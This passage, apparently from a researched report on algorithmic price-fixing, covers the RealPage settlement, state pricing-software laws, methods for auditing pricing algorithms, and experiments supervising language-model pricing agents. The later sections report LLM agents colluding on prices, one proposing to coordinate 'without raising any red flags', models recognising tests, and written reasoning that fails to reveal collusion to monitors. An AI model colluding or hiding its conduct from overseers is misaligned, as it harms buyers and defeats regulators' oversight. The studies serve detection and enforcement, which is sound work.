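The evidence against Cendyn includes allegations that one of its executives advised hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that fierce competition brings, and that the company led industry discussions on how to avoid price wars. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic that sells a general model to two competing shops gives no such advice and usually does not know that they compete. Published tests make it increasingly foreseeable that some models will fix prices, but AC-Treuhand's liability also depended on an intention to help the cartel. Without that intention, the shops that instructed the agents and kept the profits are much easier to hold liable than the model's developer.

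## What limits have courts and legislatures put on pricing software?

American limits on pricing software mostly cover the confidential data a vendor may pool and the pressure it may put on customers to follow its advice. The most detailed are in the Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, the rental software company. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls it the first such settlement with a provider of pricing algorithms. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), so its terms now bind the company. Those terms would have done little to stop the independent learning agents that reached high prices in experiments.

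### How the software allegedly aligned rents

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two ways in which RealPage allegedly coordinated landlords. In one, YieldStar and a newer product, AI Revenue Management, used landlords' confidential records of applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy to recommend rents to competing landlords. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that advocates stronger competition enforcement, writes that RealPage updated its customers' data every night. The data included the rent tenants paid after discounts, which a competitor could not learn from an advertisement.

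The other was through the design of the software. The programs used competing buildings' rents to set a price floor and a price ceiling for each type of apartment. According to the complaint, a recommendation could go above the ceiling but never below the floor. Suppose competing buildings charge between $1,300 and $1,700. If demand is weak and the model calculates a rent of $1,240, the program recommends $1,300. If demand is strong and the model calculates $1,800, the program can recommend $1,800. When weak and strong demand are equally common, the floor raises the average recommendation by $30. If every building followed the recommendations, none would undercut its cheapest competitor.

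RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords allegedly discussed pricing strategies. The company denies wrongdoing. It settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations against it are true.

### Limits on data

RealPage may no longer use other landlords' nonpublic data when its software calculates a rent. It must base each recommendation on the landlord's own records and on public information, such as advertised rents. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) makes an exception for new buildings, which have no leasing history to estimate demand from. If the landlord owns no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's records until the new building has two years of its own. Those records must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same records for two competing landlords, since identical inputs would tend to produce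 matching rents.

The settlement also limits the data RealPage can use to train the models that predict whether a prospective tenant will apply and whether a current one will renew. The ban on live data would achieve little if RealPage could retrain those models every week on competitors' latest leases, so other landlords' training data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force. Most leases last a year and only about 7% run longer, so the settlement treats lease records as expired once they are 16 months old. RealPage may train only one model on other landlords' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer at a given rent.

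Even old data could teach a model how rents behave in a particular city. The settlement therefore allows RealPage's three existing models to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and it bars any new model trained on nonpublic data from distinguishing between parts of the country at all. The Justice Department reasons that states tend to be larger than the metropolitan areas in which landlords compete. However, Rhode Island and the District of Columbia, which the settlement counts as a state, both lie entirely inside metropolitan areas that extend beyond their borders.

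RealPage must also stop surveying landlords by phone or email for nonpublic data to use in pricing, though it may make limited use of survey data from before September 30, 2024. Collecting asking rents remains legal, because a rent that a leasing office quotes to a prospective tenant counts as public under the settlement.

### Limits on design

The terms on product features mainly protect a landlord that wants to charge less. If a landlord lets recommendations go 5% above the ceiling, the software must also let them go 5% below the floor. The landlord must choose any cap on daily changes, and the cap must be the same for increases and decreases. With a cap of 3% on increases and 1% on decreases, a rent could rise by 10% in four days but would take ten days to fall back.

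RealPage is not allowed to reduce the number of apartments a landlord aims to let, because a lower target pushes up the recommended rent. When a building reaches its target, the software can use only that building's own information to raise the rent. Landlords who want the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the limits themselves. RealPage is also not allowed to reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. Guests in the Atlantic City hotel case alleged this kind of pressure.

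None of these terms requires the software to recommend the rent that is best for the individual landlord. A program could calculate the rents that maximise its customers' joint profit and still satisfy the rules on floors, caps and overrides.

### What the monitor may inspect

Under the settlement, the Justice Department selects a monitor, whom the court appoints and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years from the date the department approves a work plan, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor may read the software's code and plain-language descriptions of it, interview employees, and obtain documents that show how RealPage trains its models and how the software calculates a rent. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only on grounds of malfeasance.

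The monitor's listed powers give much better access to commercial pricing software than any researcher has had. They cover code, documents and interviews, but do not expressly include running the software on made-up markets, which Harrington proposed. The court can grant further powers. The public will learn little from the monitor's annual reports, because the settlement keeps them confidential outside legal proceedings.

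The monitor checks whether RealPage follows the rules, not whether rents become competitive. The American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department to also track rents in the affected cities. The department can reopen the case within five years if it decides that the settlement has not fully repaired the harm, but that would be hard to judge without rent data.

### Can software coordinate on public data?

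The institute's main objection is that a shared program can coordinate landlords without using confidential data. It imagines RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% increase to every customer in a city. Each landlord expects its competitors to have received similar advice, so it feels safe raising its own rent by 10%.

Competition might undo such an increase, because each landlord could win tenants by charging less. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates for competing landlords suggest that the incentive to do so would be weak. If all the buildings raised a typical rent of $1,374 by 10% and one then returned to the original rent, its profit would rise by only about 3%, and it would need room for over a third more tenants. Few buildings have that many empty apartments. A common recommendation could therefore keep rents high for some time, even if every landlord were free to reject it.

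The institute also points to data that a landlord collects about its competitors and enters into the software, which the settlement exempts from its ban on using competitors' data to calculate rents. A landlord that learned its rivals' plans could enter them and receive a recommendation based on them, although RealPage could not pass the information to anyone else. The Justice Department's text forbids RealPage from training its models on such data, contrary to what the institute claims.

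Another complaint is that the definition of a competitor could limit the ban to buildings that do not use RealPage's pricing software, which would let the company go on pooling all its customers' data. The institute itself thinks other passages favour a stricter reading. The Justice Department has also explained that each recommendation must be based on a landlord's own nonpublic data or on public data, which supports that reading.

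The objection about common pricing rules is harder to answer, and some reactions to the settlement support it. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for RealPage, told National Mortgage Professional that the department had been willing to "bless the legality" of changes the company had already made or planned (*RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). The law firm Taft advised landlords that they could carry on mostly as before (*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*). Basel Musharbash, an antimonopoly lawyer quoted by Common Dreams, called the deal "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

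### Would a trial have achieved more?

The Justice Department defends the settlement by saying it obtained what it would have sought at trial, which was court orders against sharing nonpublic data, features that may align prices and discussions of pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings. The settlement covers all three. Gail Slater, then the department's antitrust chief, stressed that it also avoided a long and expensive trial, according to Fortune (2025). After reading eight public comments, the department told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem, as Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*.

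This is a good argument about remedies, since the department might have lost at trial and obtained nothing. But a trial could have produced a ruling on whether landlords break the law by adopting common pricing rules that use only public data. The settlement leaves that question open for every other vendor.

The trial remedies that the department lists do not include a penalty, although critics also object that RealPage paid none. Renters got money through separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 landlords. In October 2026 a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That sum equals about three and a half months of the extra rent implied by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate.

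Several states are still suing RealPage. They have asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Greystar, a large landlord, paid a group of states $7 million and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents, WSOC-TV reports.

The Justice Department's later settlements with landlords are stricter in some respects. Pinnacle, one of the country's largest apartment managers, agreed in September 2026 not to use outside pricing software trained on other landlords' data, however old. The vendor must also certify that its product complies, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). A July settlement bars another manager, Willow Bridge, from agreeing with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. This term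 comes closer to addressing the institute's concern about common pricing rules. But the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) lets Willow Bridge use any product that meets the RealPage terms, including one trained on competitors' year-old data.

### State laws

The settlement binds only RealPage, but state laws can cover every vendor and its customers. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all products. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The definition does not distinguish public from confidential data. But using such an algorithm is illegal only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal, or if the user or vendor coerces someone into adopting its recommendations.

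AB 325 may matter more for how it changes lawsuits. Under California's cartel law, plaintiffs now only have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, without also alleging facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This makes it easier to get past the stage at which the trial judges dismissed both casino-hotel cases, though plaintiffs must still prove an agreement to win.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but restricts software more tightly. It applies to programs that collect rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords and use them to recommend rents or other lease terms. It has no general exception for public data, so a product that satisfies the federal settlement could still be unlawful in New York. Landlords can break the law by knowingly or recklessly following such a program's recommendations. RealPage sued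 to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech. Connecticut's law on rental software is closer to the settlement because it targets nonpublic competitor data.

New York also requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. That law concerns what a seller knows about a buyer, so two sellers could display the notice and still fix prices with each other.

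### What the limits would do to learning agents

The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations would comply with almost all the RealPage terms. Each program needs only its own profits and its competitor's last price, which is public in most shops. The age limit on training data does not apply to public prices. Equal caps on increases and decreases would not help much, because the programs could already cut their prices and had learned that doing so was unprofitable. The rule against pressing the software's customers to accept a price would not apply when the software sets the price without anyone's approval.

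Language-model agents come closer to falling under the state laws. Two shops that use the same model and show it each other's prices may well be using a common pricing algorithm as California defines it, but they would break AB 325 only if they had an agreement or someone coerced them. If two New York landlords did the same, their agents might count as coordinating software, depending on whether reading public listings counts as collecting rents from the owners. No special law is needed for the vending agents that agreed on a minimum price by email, since their messages are evidence of an ordinary cartel.

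A ban on using competitors' public prices would cover more of the experiments. When Bichler and colleagues hid each Gemini seller's price from the other, prices fell, although a seller can still learn from its own sales that high prices are profitable. The ban would also stop a shop's software from matching a competitor's sale prices.

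## Can an auditor tell from prices alone whether an algorithm is competing?

An auditor can use prices to decide what to investigate, but can rarely tell from prices alone whether a seller is competing. In the two-seller market, a steady price of 1.925 is the monopoly price if each product costs 1 to make, but the competitive price if each costs about 1.53. An auditor who also has a seller's sales records and costs can test whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently. An auditor who can run the software can see how it responds to prices that never occurred in the market. Neither check proves that anyone agreed on a price.

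### Screens for suspicious prices

A screen is a statistic that an authority calculates for many markets to pick out those worth investigating. Common warning signs are prices that don't change when costs do, rivals' prices that move together, and a sudden change in how a firm prices. Each can also have an innocent cause. Two petrol stations with the same supplier may raise prices on the same day without colluding, and a firm that installs new software may change its pricing abruptly even if the software competes. Stability also doesn't show whether a price is competitive, because two sellers can hold a price of 1.78 as steadily as one of 1.473.

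Researchers have often tested screens on cartels that authorities had already caught. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) tested them on two Italian cases, in Campania and Brindisi. Screens using data from one electricity market classified 61% of observations correctly in Campania and 90% in Brindisi. Adding data from a second market raised accuracy to 79% and 96%. Results for rigged auctions are similar. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025), a model trained in some markets and applied to others was right 80–90% of the time, although the signs of collusion varied widely between markets.

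Even a screen that is right 90% of the time raises many false alarms when cartels are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel. The screen flags 45 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 competitive markets, so about two thirds of the resulting investigations would start from a false alarm. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) points out that such investigations can have legal consequences for the firms. Its screens became less accurate as more honest bidders took part alongside the cartel. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) warns that firms that know about a screen can try to beat it. Adding a random cent or two to each price would defeat a simple test for stable prices at almost no cost.

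An auditor might instead wait for one seller to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that this test can mislead. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and then switched learning off. When they forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other's price fell in 1,013 pairs, which looks like punishment. But when they forced one to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other's price also fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point.

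A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the response did deter brief cuts. But a program that planned its prices perfectly against its partner's fixed strategy would have earned 17.5% more on average. This weakens Calvano and colleagues' earlier evidence that many pairs were already playing their best replies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the test behind that evidence as covering only one-step changes, and in a small rerun with the original stopping rule they still found an average gain of 10.4%. An auditor with only market prices would see even less of each program's strategy, because prices show only how it responded to the situations that arose.

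### Could the seller have earned more?

The regret audit avoids the question of why a seller keeps its price high. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat a seller as competing if it charges close to the most profitable price given what its rivals are charging. They measure the shortfall as calibrated regret, also called swap regret:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p)]

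The sum runs over T rounds. In each round, p is the price the seller charged, c is its cost per unit, and x(p) is the quantity it would sell at price p if its rivals' prices stayed the same. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, for example every 1.925 with 1.66. Calibrated regret is the average gain from the best such rule. If a program draws its prices at random, the formula averages over the possible prices, weighted by the probabilities it used.

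If both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.925, either could raise its profit by 0.074 per round, or 22%, by switching to about 1.66. Both therefore fail any test that allows less regret than that. If both charge 1.473, neither can raise its profit by switching to another price, so regret is zero.

The formula holds rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation. A seller that keeps its price at 1.925 for fear of a price war has the same regret as one that has never tried a lower price. The audit therefore covers both learned punishment and mistakes that lead to high prices without any punishment. American cartel law is narrower, because it lets a firm keep its price up when it expects rivals to match a cut, so Hartline and colleagues propose the audit as a possible new legal standard.

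### What the seller must record

The seller must keep a record of the price it charged in each round, how much it sold, and the probability its program assigned to each price. The auditor doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices.

The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged. Suppose a program charges 1.66 in 2% of rounds, chosen at random, and sells to 62% of buyers when it does. The auditor divides 0.62 by 0.02 and counts 31 for each of those rounds and zero for the others. The average over all rounds is then 0.62, which is the share of buyers who would have bought if the price had been 1.66 for the whole period.

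An audit based on prices alone works only if the program sometimes tries each price. A firm can make almost any program, including an LLM agent, meet this condition by adding a small wrapper that occasionally picks a price at random and otherwise uses the program's choice. Hartline and colleagues prove that the wrapper reduces profit only slightly if the original program does not depend on taking part in every round.

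The auditor then picks a limit r and an error rate, say 5%. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes at least 95% of the time. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every cost the auditor considers possible fails at least 95% of the time. Between those levels the test guarantees nothing. The number of rounds that is certain to be enough is

2 × ln(2k² / f) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/q + 1)²

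where k is the number of possible prices, f the error rate, p_max the highest price and q the smallest probability of trying any price. To catch the sellers at 1.925, 2r can be at most 0.074. With the 15 prices from the simulations, each tried at least 1% of the time, the formula gives about 118 billion rounds. A shop that reprices every 15 minutes would need more than three million years. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates the result in a form that implies that halving the limit roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

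The formula describes the worst case, and rough estimates become useful with much less data than it implies. But the test adds a margin for error that shrinks only as data accumulates, so honest sellers with short records also fail. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the method currently suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

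Their version relaxes the requirement that a seller try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales figure that fits the records. Raising a price cannot increase sales, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than at the nearest lower price the seller tried. The result is called pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the records. A shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 can have lost at most one cent per sale, so the missing price hardly matters.

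A seller that never varies its price cannot pass the audit, even if it is competitive. If it has always charged 1.473, the auditor has no evidence to rule out that a slightly lower price would have attracted every buyer.

### Why one best price is too weak a standard

A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging a single price throughout. Many common learning algorithms keep this regret low, but the measure misses some obvious failures to compete. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and would compete at prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 2 also charges 0.66.

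This earns seller 1 about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would earn about 0.177, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. It does have calibrated regret, because it would earn about 0.191 if it changed only its price of 0.66 to 0.60.

The refined paper shows that a rival can exploit the weaker standard even when nobody has private information. Many algorithms that meet the standard favour whichever price would have earned the most in total so far. Suppose seller B works this way and can charge only 1.473 or 1.66. Seller A charges 1.925 for the first 100 rounds, and B earns 0.412 per round at 1.66, compared with the 0.368 it would earn at 1.473. A then cuts its price to 1.55. B would now earn more per round at 1.473, but 1.66 still has the higher total, so B keeps charging it for about 220 more rounds.

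Over the 320 rounds, A earns about 0.27 a round and B about 0.29, both well above the competitive profit of 0.223. B passes the weaker test because no single price would have earned it more. A would fail because it would have earned more by charging 1.55 throughout. But Hartline and colleagues prove that in some markets both sellers can pass while each charges more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds. At least one of those sellers must fail a test for calibrated regret, because prices are competitive whenever neither seller has any.

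### The problem of unknown costs

The auditor usually does not know a seller's cost. It therefore calculates regret for every cost in a range it considers possible and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt:

plausible regret = min over possible costs c of calibrated regret at c

In the two-seller market, an auditor who is unsure of a seller's cost can miss a monopoly price completely. When both sellers charge 1.925, each has 36.5% of the buyers. The competitive margin is then 0.25 divided by 0.635, or about 0.39, which implies a cost of about 1.53. A seller with that cost would be right to charge 1.925, so if the auditor's range of possible costs extends to 1.53, the seller's plausible regret is zero even though its true cost is 1. If the range extends only to 1.2, measured regret still drops from 0.074 to about 0.031.

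This can happen even if the firm does not lie. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers that used their true costs and usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but would be only about 0.003 if its cost were 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit at a cost of 0.1 and pass at 0.3. An auditor must therefore verify costs from invoices and accounts, and vendors could help by logging the costs their customers enter. The method also assumes that a seller's cost stays constant, which fits petrol stations poorly.

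Aaron Roth objected that a seller may also fail the audit only because it prices badly. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. The objection is stronger for LLM agents, which firms may choose for abilities other than pricing. An agent that drifts to a price of 3 and loses most of its customers would fail the audit, although a better pricing program would be a more suitable response than a cartel investigation.

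### Running the software in a test market

An authority with access to the software can put it in situations that never arose in the market. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, tried this at Brazil's competition authority. Their test market has two sellers with a cost of 2 per unit. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1,400 − 200p + 100r units. Each seller earns 3,200 at the competitive price of 6 and 3,600 at the monopoly price of 8.

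The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, both well behind current models. Some received an extra sentence encouraging them to explore prices to increase profit, and some of those could also chat. The table gives the two sellers' median prices, with their average profit in brackets.

| Model and language | Basic instructions | Told to explore | Told to explore, with chat |
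|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20 (3,178) | 7.30 and 7.30 (3,371) | 6.79 and 6.82 (3,085) |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00 (3,495) | 8.30 and 8.30 (3,557) | 4.95 and 5.44 (2,729) |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36 (3,425) | 7.01 and 8.90 (3,311) | 7.02 and 7.21 (3,099) |

Adding one sentence raised Gemini's Portuguese prices from just over 7 to above the monopoly price. The agents that could chat talked about avoiding price wars, and in one run they agreed to raise prices in steps of 5 to 10 cents. One agent suggested finding a way to coordinate "without raising any red flags". Yet in all three chat runs the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. According to the article's text, Gemini with chat did better in Portuguese than in English, but the article's figures for prices, profits and quantities show the reverse.

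An authority should not read much into any single cell of the table. Neves and Bussmann chose representative runs, so chance could explain many of the differences between languages and models. More runs would be affordable, since a basic 400-round run cost about 18 cents with Gemini and $1.51 with Sabiá-3.

Choosing the rival is harder, because collusion learned in training tends to break down with unfamiliar rivals, as Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings. On their price index, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly, the average fell from 0.67 with the original rival to 0.13 with an unfamiliar one. An authority that tested one firm's program against a stand-in could easily clear it, even if the program keeps prices high with its real competitor. To avoid this mistake, the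 authority would need both firms' software.

A test market can also overstate the likelihood of collusion if the authority pairs two copies of a program that would face a different rival in practice. However, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive a change of rival when each program remembered only its own last price, because the programs then learned simpler patterns. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that some trained Q-learning programs collude robustly even with a rival that has chosen its best response to them. In that study, unequal costs greatly reduced collusion once firms chose their strategies rationally.

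Software may also behave differently because it is being tested. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. The vending-machine experiments showed that language models can recognise a test without being programmed to. Hartline and colleagues add that a pricing program may take in so many kinds of data that an authority could try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

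### Mapping a program's responses

An authority can test a simple program on every possible input. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes recording what two fixed programs would charge after every possible pair of prices, then drawing an arrow from each pair to the next. With three possible prices, there are nine pairs. If both programs always compete, all nine arrows point to the competitive price. In a typical collusive case, seven of the nine pairs lead first to the competitive price, as a punishment, and then to the high price.

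The map therefore has a bottleneck, which an auditor can find without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. In 1,800 Q-learning runs, the size of the bottleneck correlated with the profit gain at 0.67. The bottleneck is therefore a useful screen, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress that finding one does not establish collusion. The programs that lowered their prices after a rival's increase could also produce a bottleneck, without deterring the most profitable price cuts. The method also misses permanent price wars, because prices never return to the high level.

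The number of questions grows quickly with the length of the program's memory. If two sellers can each choose from 15 prices, a one-round memory requires 225 questions and a two-round memory requires 50,625. An LLM agent that reads 100 rounds of history and its own notes has far too many possible inputs to map this way. The authority must also verify that the program it tests is the one the firm uses.

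### Choosing a check

| | Screens | Regret audit | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Prices or bids, preferably from many markets | One seller's prices, sales, price probabilities and verified costs | A realistic model of buyers and costs, and the rivals' software |
| Access to the software | None | None, but the seller must log its price probabilities | The authority must be able to run it, though not to read its code |
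| Proof of an agreement | None, but a result can justify searching for one | None, since it tests each seller separately | None, since messages in a test are not messages between the firms |
| Agents that change often | Still usable, but an update can cause a false alarm | Covers whichever version set the price, but needs a long record | Applies only to the version and instructions tested |

Frequent changes to an agent can hide a bad version from the regret audit, because the audit averages over the whole record. Suppose a firm updates its agent every month, and one version in ten holds the price at 1.925 while the others compete. The firm's average regret is about 0.0074, well below the limit of 0.037 used above. Auditing each month separately would in principle catch the bad version, but each audit would have a tenth as much data, and the test already needs too much. A simulation could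 check each new version within hours, provided the firm hands over the same model, instructions and market data it uses to set real prices.

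## Does supervising a language-model agent or reading its reasoning prevent collusion?

Supervision lowers the prices that some language-model agents charge, but no method has worked on every model. In two experiments from 2026, penalties that reduced an agent's profit worked better than warnings or written bans. An agent's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is colluding.

LLM agents seemed easier to supervise than older algorithms because they can write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they set a price. A supervisor or another model could read this text and intervene when the agent plans to keep prices up. Fish and colleagues found some support for this idea when they changed GPT-4's prices slightly by replacing its notes. But it works only if the text describes what drives the prices and the reader can tell collusive reasoning from ordinary business reasoning.

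### Do honest agents collude less?

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in the two-seller market. Copies of the same model competed for 300 rounds per run, with six to ten runs per model. Each agent saw both sellers' last prices and its own total profit so far, then reasoned step by step before choosing a price.

Lee and Park compared the text with the behaviour in two ways. One measure, structural faithfulness, is whether an agent correctly describes what affects what. They used another model to list the causal claims in the reasoning, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's own sales, and used statistical tests to look for the same relationships in the record of prices, sales and profits. A score of 1 means the claimed relationships match those found in the record.

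The intent gap measures how far an agent's stated attitude differs from its pricing. A keyword search labelled each round's reasoning competitive, cooperative or neutral. A price counted as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if about the same. The gap is 0 if the reasoning and the prices have the same mix of labels, and 1 if they have no labels in common.

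| Model | Profit gain | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

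A supervisor who distrusted agents with low structural faithfulness would have investigated Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, but also Llama, which was selling at a loss. GPT-5, which charged supracompetitive prices, would have passed with the best score.

Lee and Park conclude that neither kind of faithfulness tracks collusion. They report a rank correlation of −0.30 between structural faithfulness and profit gain. The averages in their table give +0.50, but with only nine models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The intent gap has a stronger rank correlation with profit gain in their figures, at −0.80. Models that colluded more tended to have stated attitudes that better matched their prices, so a search for dishonest agents would have mostly flagged the models that colluded less. This pattern may only reflect the difference between large commercial models and small open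 ones, which never used cooperative language.

Both measures are crude. Two sellers that both hold their price at 1.925 always match each other's last price, so the intent rule labels every round neutral, just as it would at the competitive price of 1.473. Structural faithfulness is hard to judge when prices are stable. In a typical run with three sellers, Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. Once prices stop moving, no statistical test can detect a reaction to a rival, even if the agent correctly described how it would react. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on those untested reactions.

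The profit gains in the table are probably too high as well. An appendix lists competitive profit as 0.183 and monopoly profit as 0.316, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. One of the average gains for Sonnet 4.5 is 1.04, which is impossible because a gain above 1 means the two sellers together earned more than a monopolist could. If Lee and Park used the appendix figures, the correct gains are about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5, which leaves the ranking of the models unchanged.

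*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that researchers could move a small DeepSeek model from nearly competitive to highly collusive prices, and that seven models that read its reasoning did not detect the change.

### Logging, revision and veto

A supervisor can also act on each price directly, whatever the agent's reasons for it. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three levels of supervision in a repeated market with two sellers. The supervisor logged the agent's decisions without intervening, asked it once to revise a price, or vetoed the price.

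The best method depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. A request to revise worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed its price below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above that level under all three methods. Anto and Vazquez report an effect of −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision on their index of supracompetitive pricing, but a firm that picked the veto because of its larger effect would have picked the wrong method for DeepSeek.

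The agents' notes suggest that the models interpreted the regulator's price limit differently. DeepSeek cut its price further than the limit required, Claude treated the limit as a feature of the market that it had discovered, and GPT-5.4 mini stayed just below it. GPT-5.4 mini's price was still supracompetitive, so the limit must have been above the competitive price. A lower limit might have reduced the price, but a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price to set one.

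Anto and Vazquez also compared three kinds of text: the agent's private notes, its public justification for a price, and a structured declaration about its own conduct. The declaration was the clearest guide to how an agent understood the rule, but none of the three was reliable. Some public justifications left out strategy that appeared in the private notes, so an authority that receives only the justifications would learn less than one that can demand the notes. The notes were sometimes uninformative too. Anto and Vazquez explain that an agent writes each text for its own purposes, not for an auditor.

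### Warnings, hidden penalties and an extra seller

Other remedies let the agent set its own price but change what it is told or what it earns. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three of them using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two instructions from the GPT-4 experiment, with seven runs of each combination. The table gives the average price over the last 50 rounds.

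| Remedy | Profit instruction | Undercutting instruction | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.325 | 1.290 | about 1.38 |

With the profit instruction, the warning reduced the excess over the competitive price by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The hidden penalty reduced the excess by about 86%, and three runs still ended above the competitive price.

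The penalty follows a 2005 model by Harrington of how cartels respond to enforcement. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. Garra's program therefore reduced the profit figure that each agent saw:

profit shown = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rose with the market's prices, but nobody told the agents about this formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. They saw only that high prices earned less. By the end, the penalty took less than 5% of profit on average, because prices had already fallen.

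This remedy does not require an agent to understand or respect the law, but real damages come years later, after a lawsuit. A pricing agent would learn from them only if its owner deducted their expected cost each round, and an owner that profits from high prices has reason to underestimate that cost.

The extra seller set random prices around 1.47 and ignored what the others did. Prices under the profit instruction fell by about 0.40. Some of this fall comes from ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price by about 0.09. The new seller's behaviour probably matters more than the number of sellers, because three language-model sellers still kept prices far above the competitive level in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, which used a different DeepSeek model. To copy this remedy, an authority would have to set up or support a real business that refuses to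 follow its rivals' prices. Garra accepts that this is much harder to justify than a penalty.

The ranking of the remedies is tentative because there were only seven runs, and Garra tested whether the two instructions still produced different prices, not whether each remedy lowered them. But other work also finds that warnings have weak effects. In 20 runs with a small DeepSeek model, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that telling agents someone would monitor their behaviour reduced the sellers' profit gain from 0.44 to 0.28, with overlapping margins of error. Telling them to avoid collusion reduced it to 0.19 but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

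### Published rules with enforced sanctions

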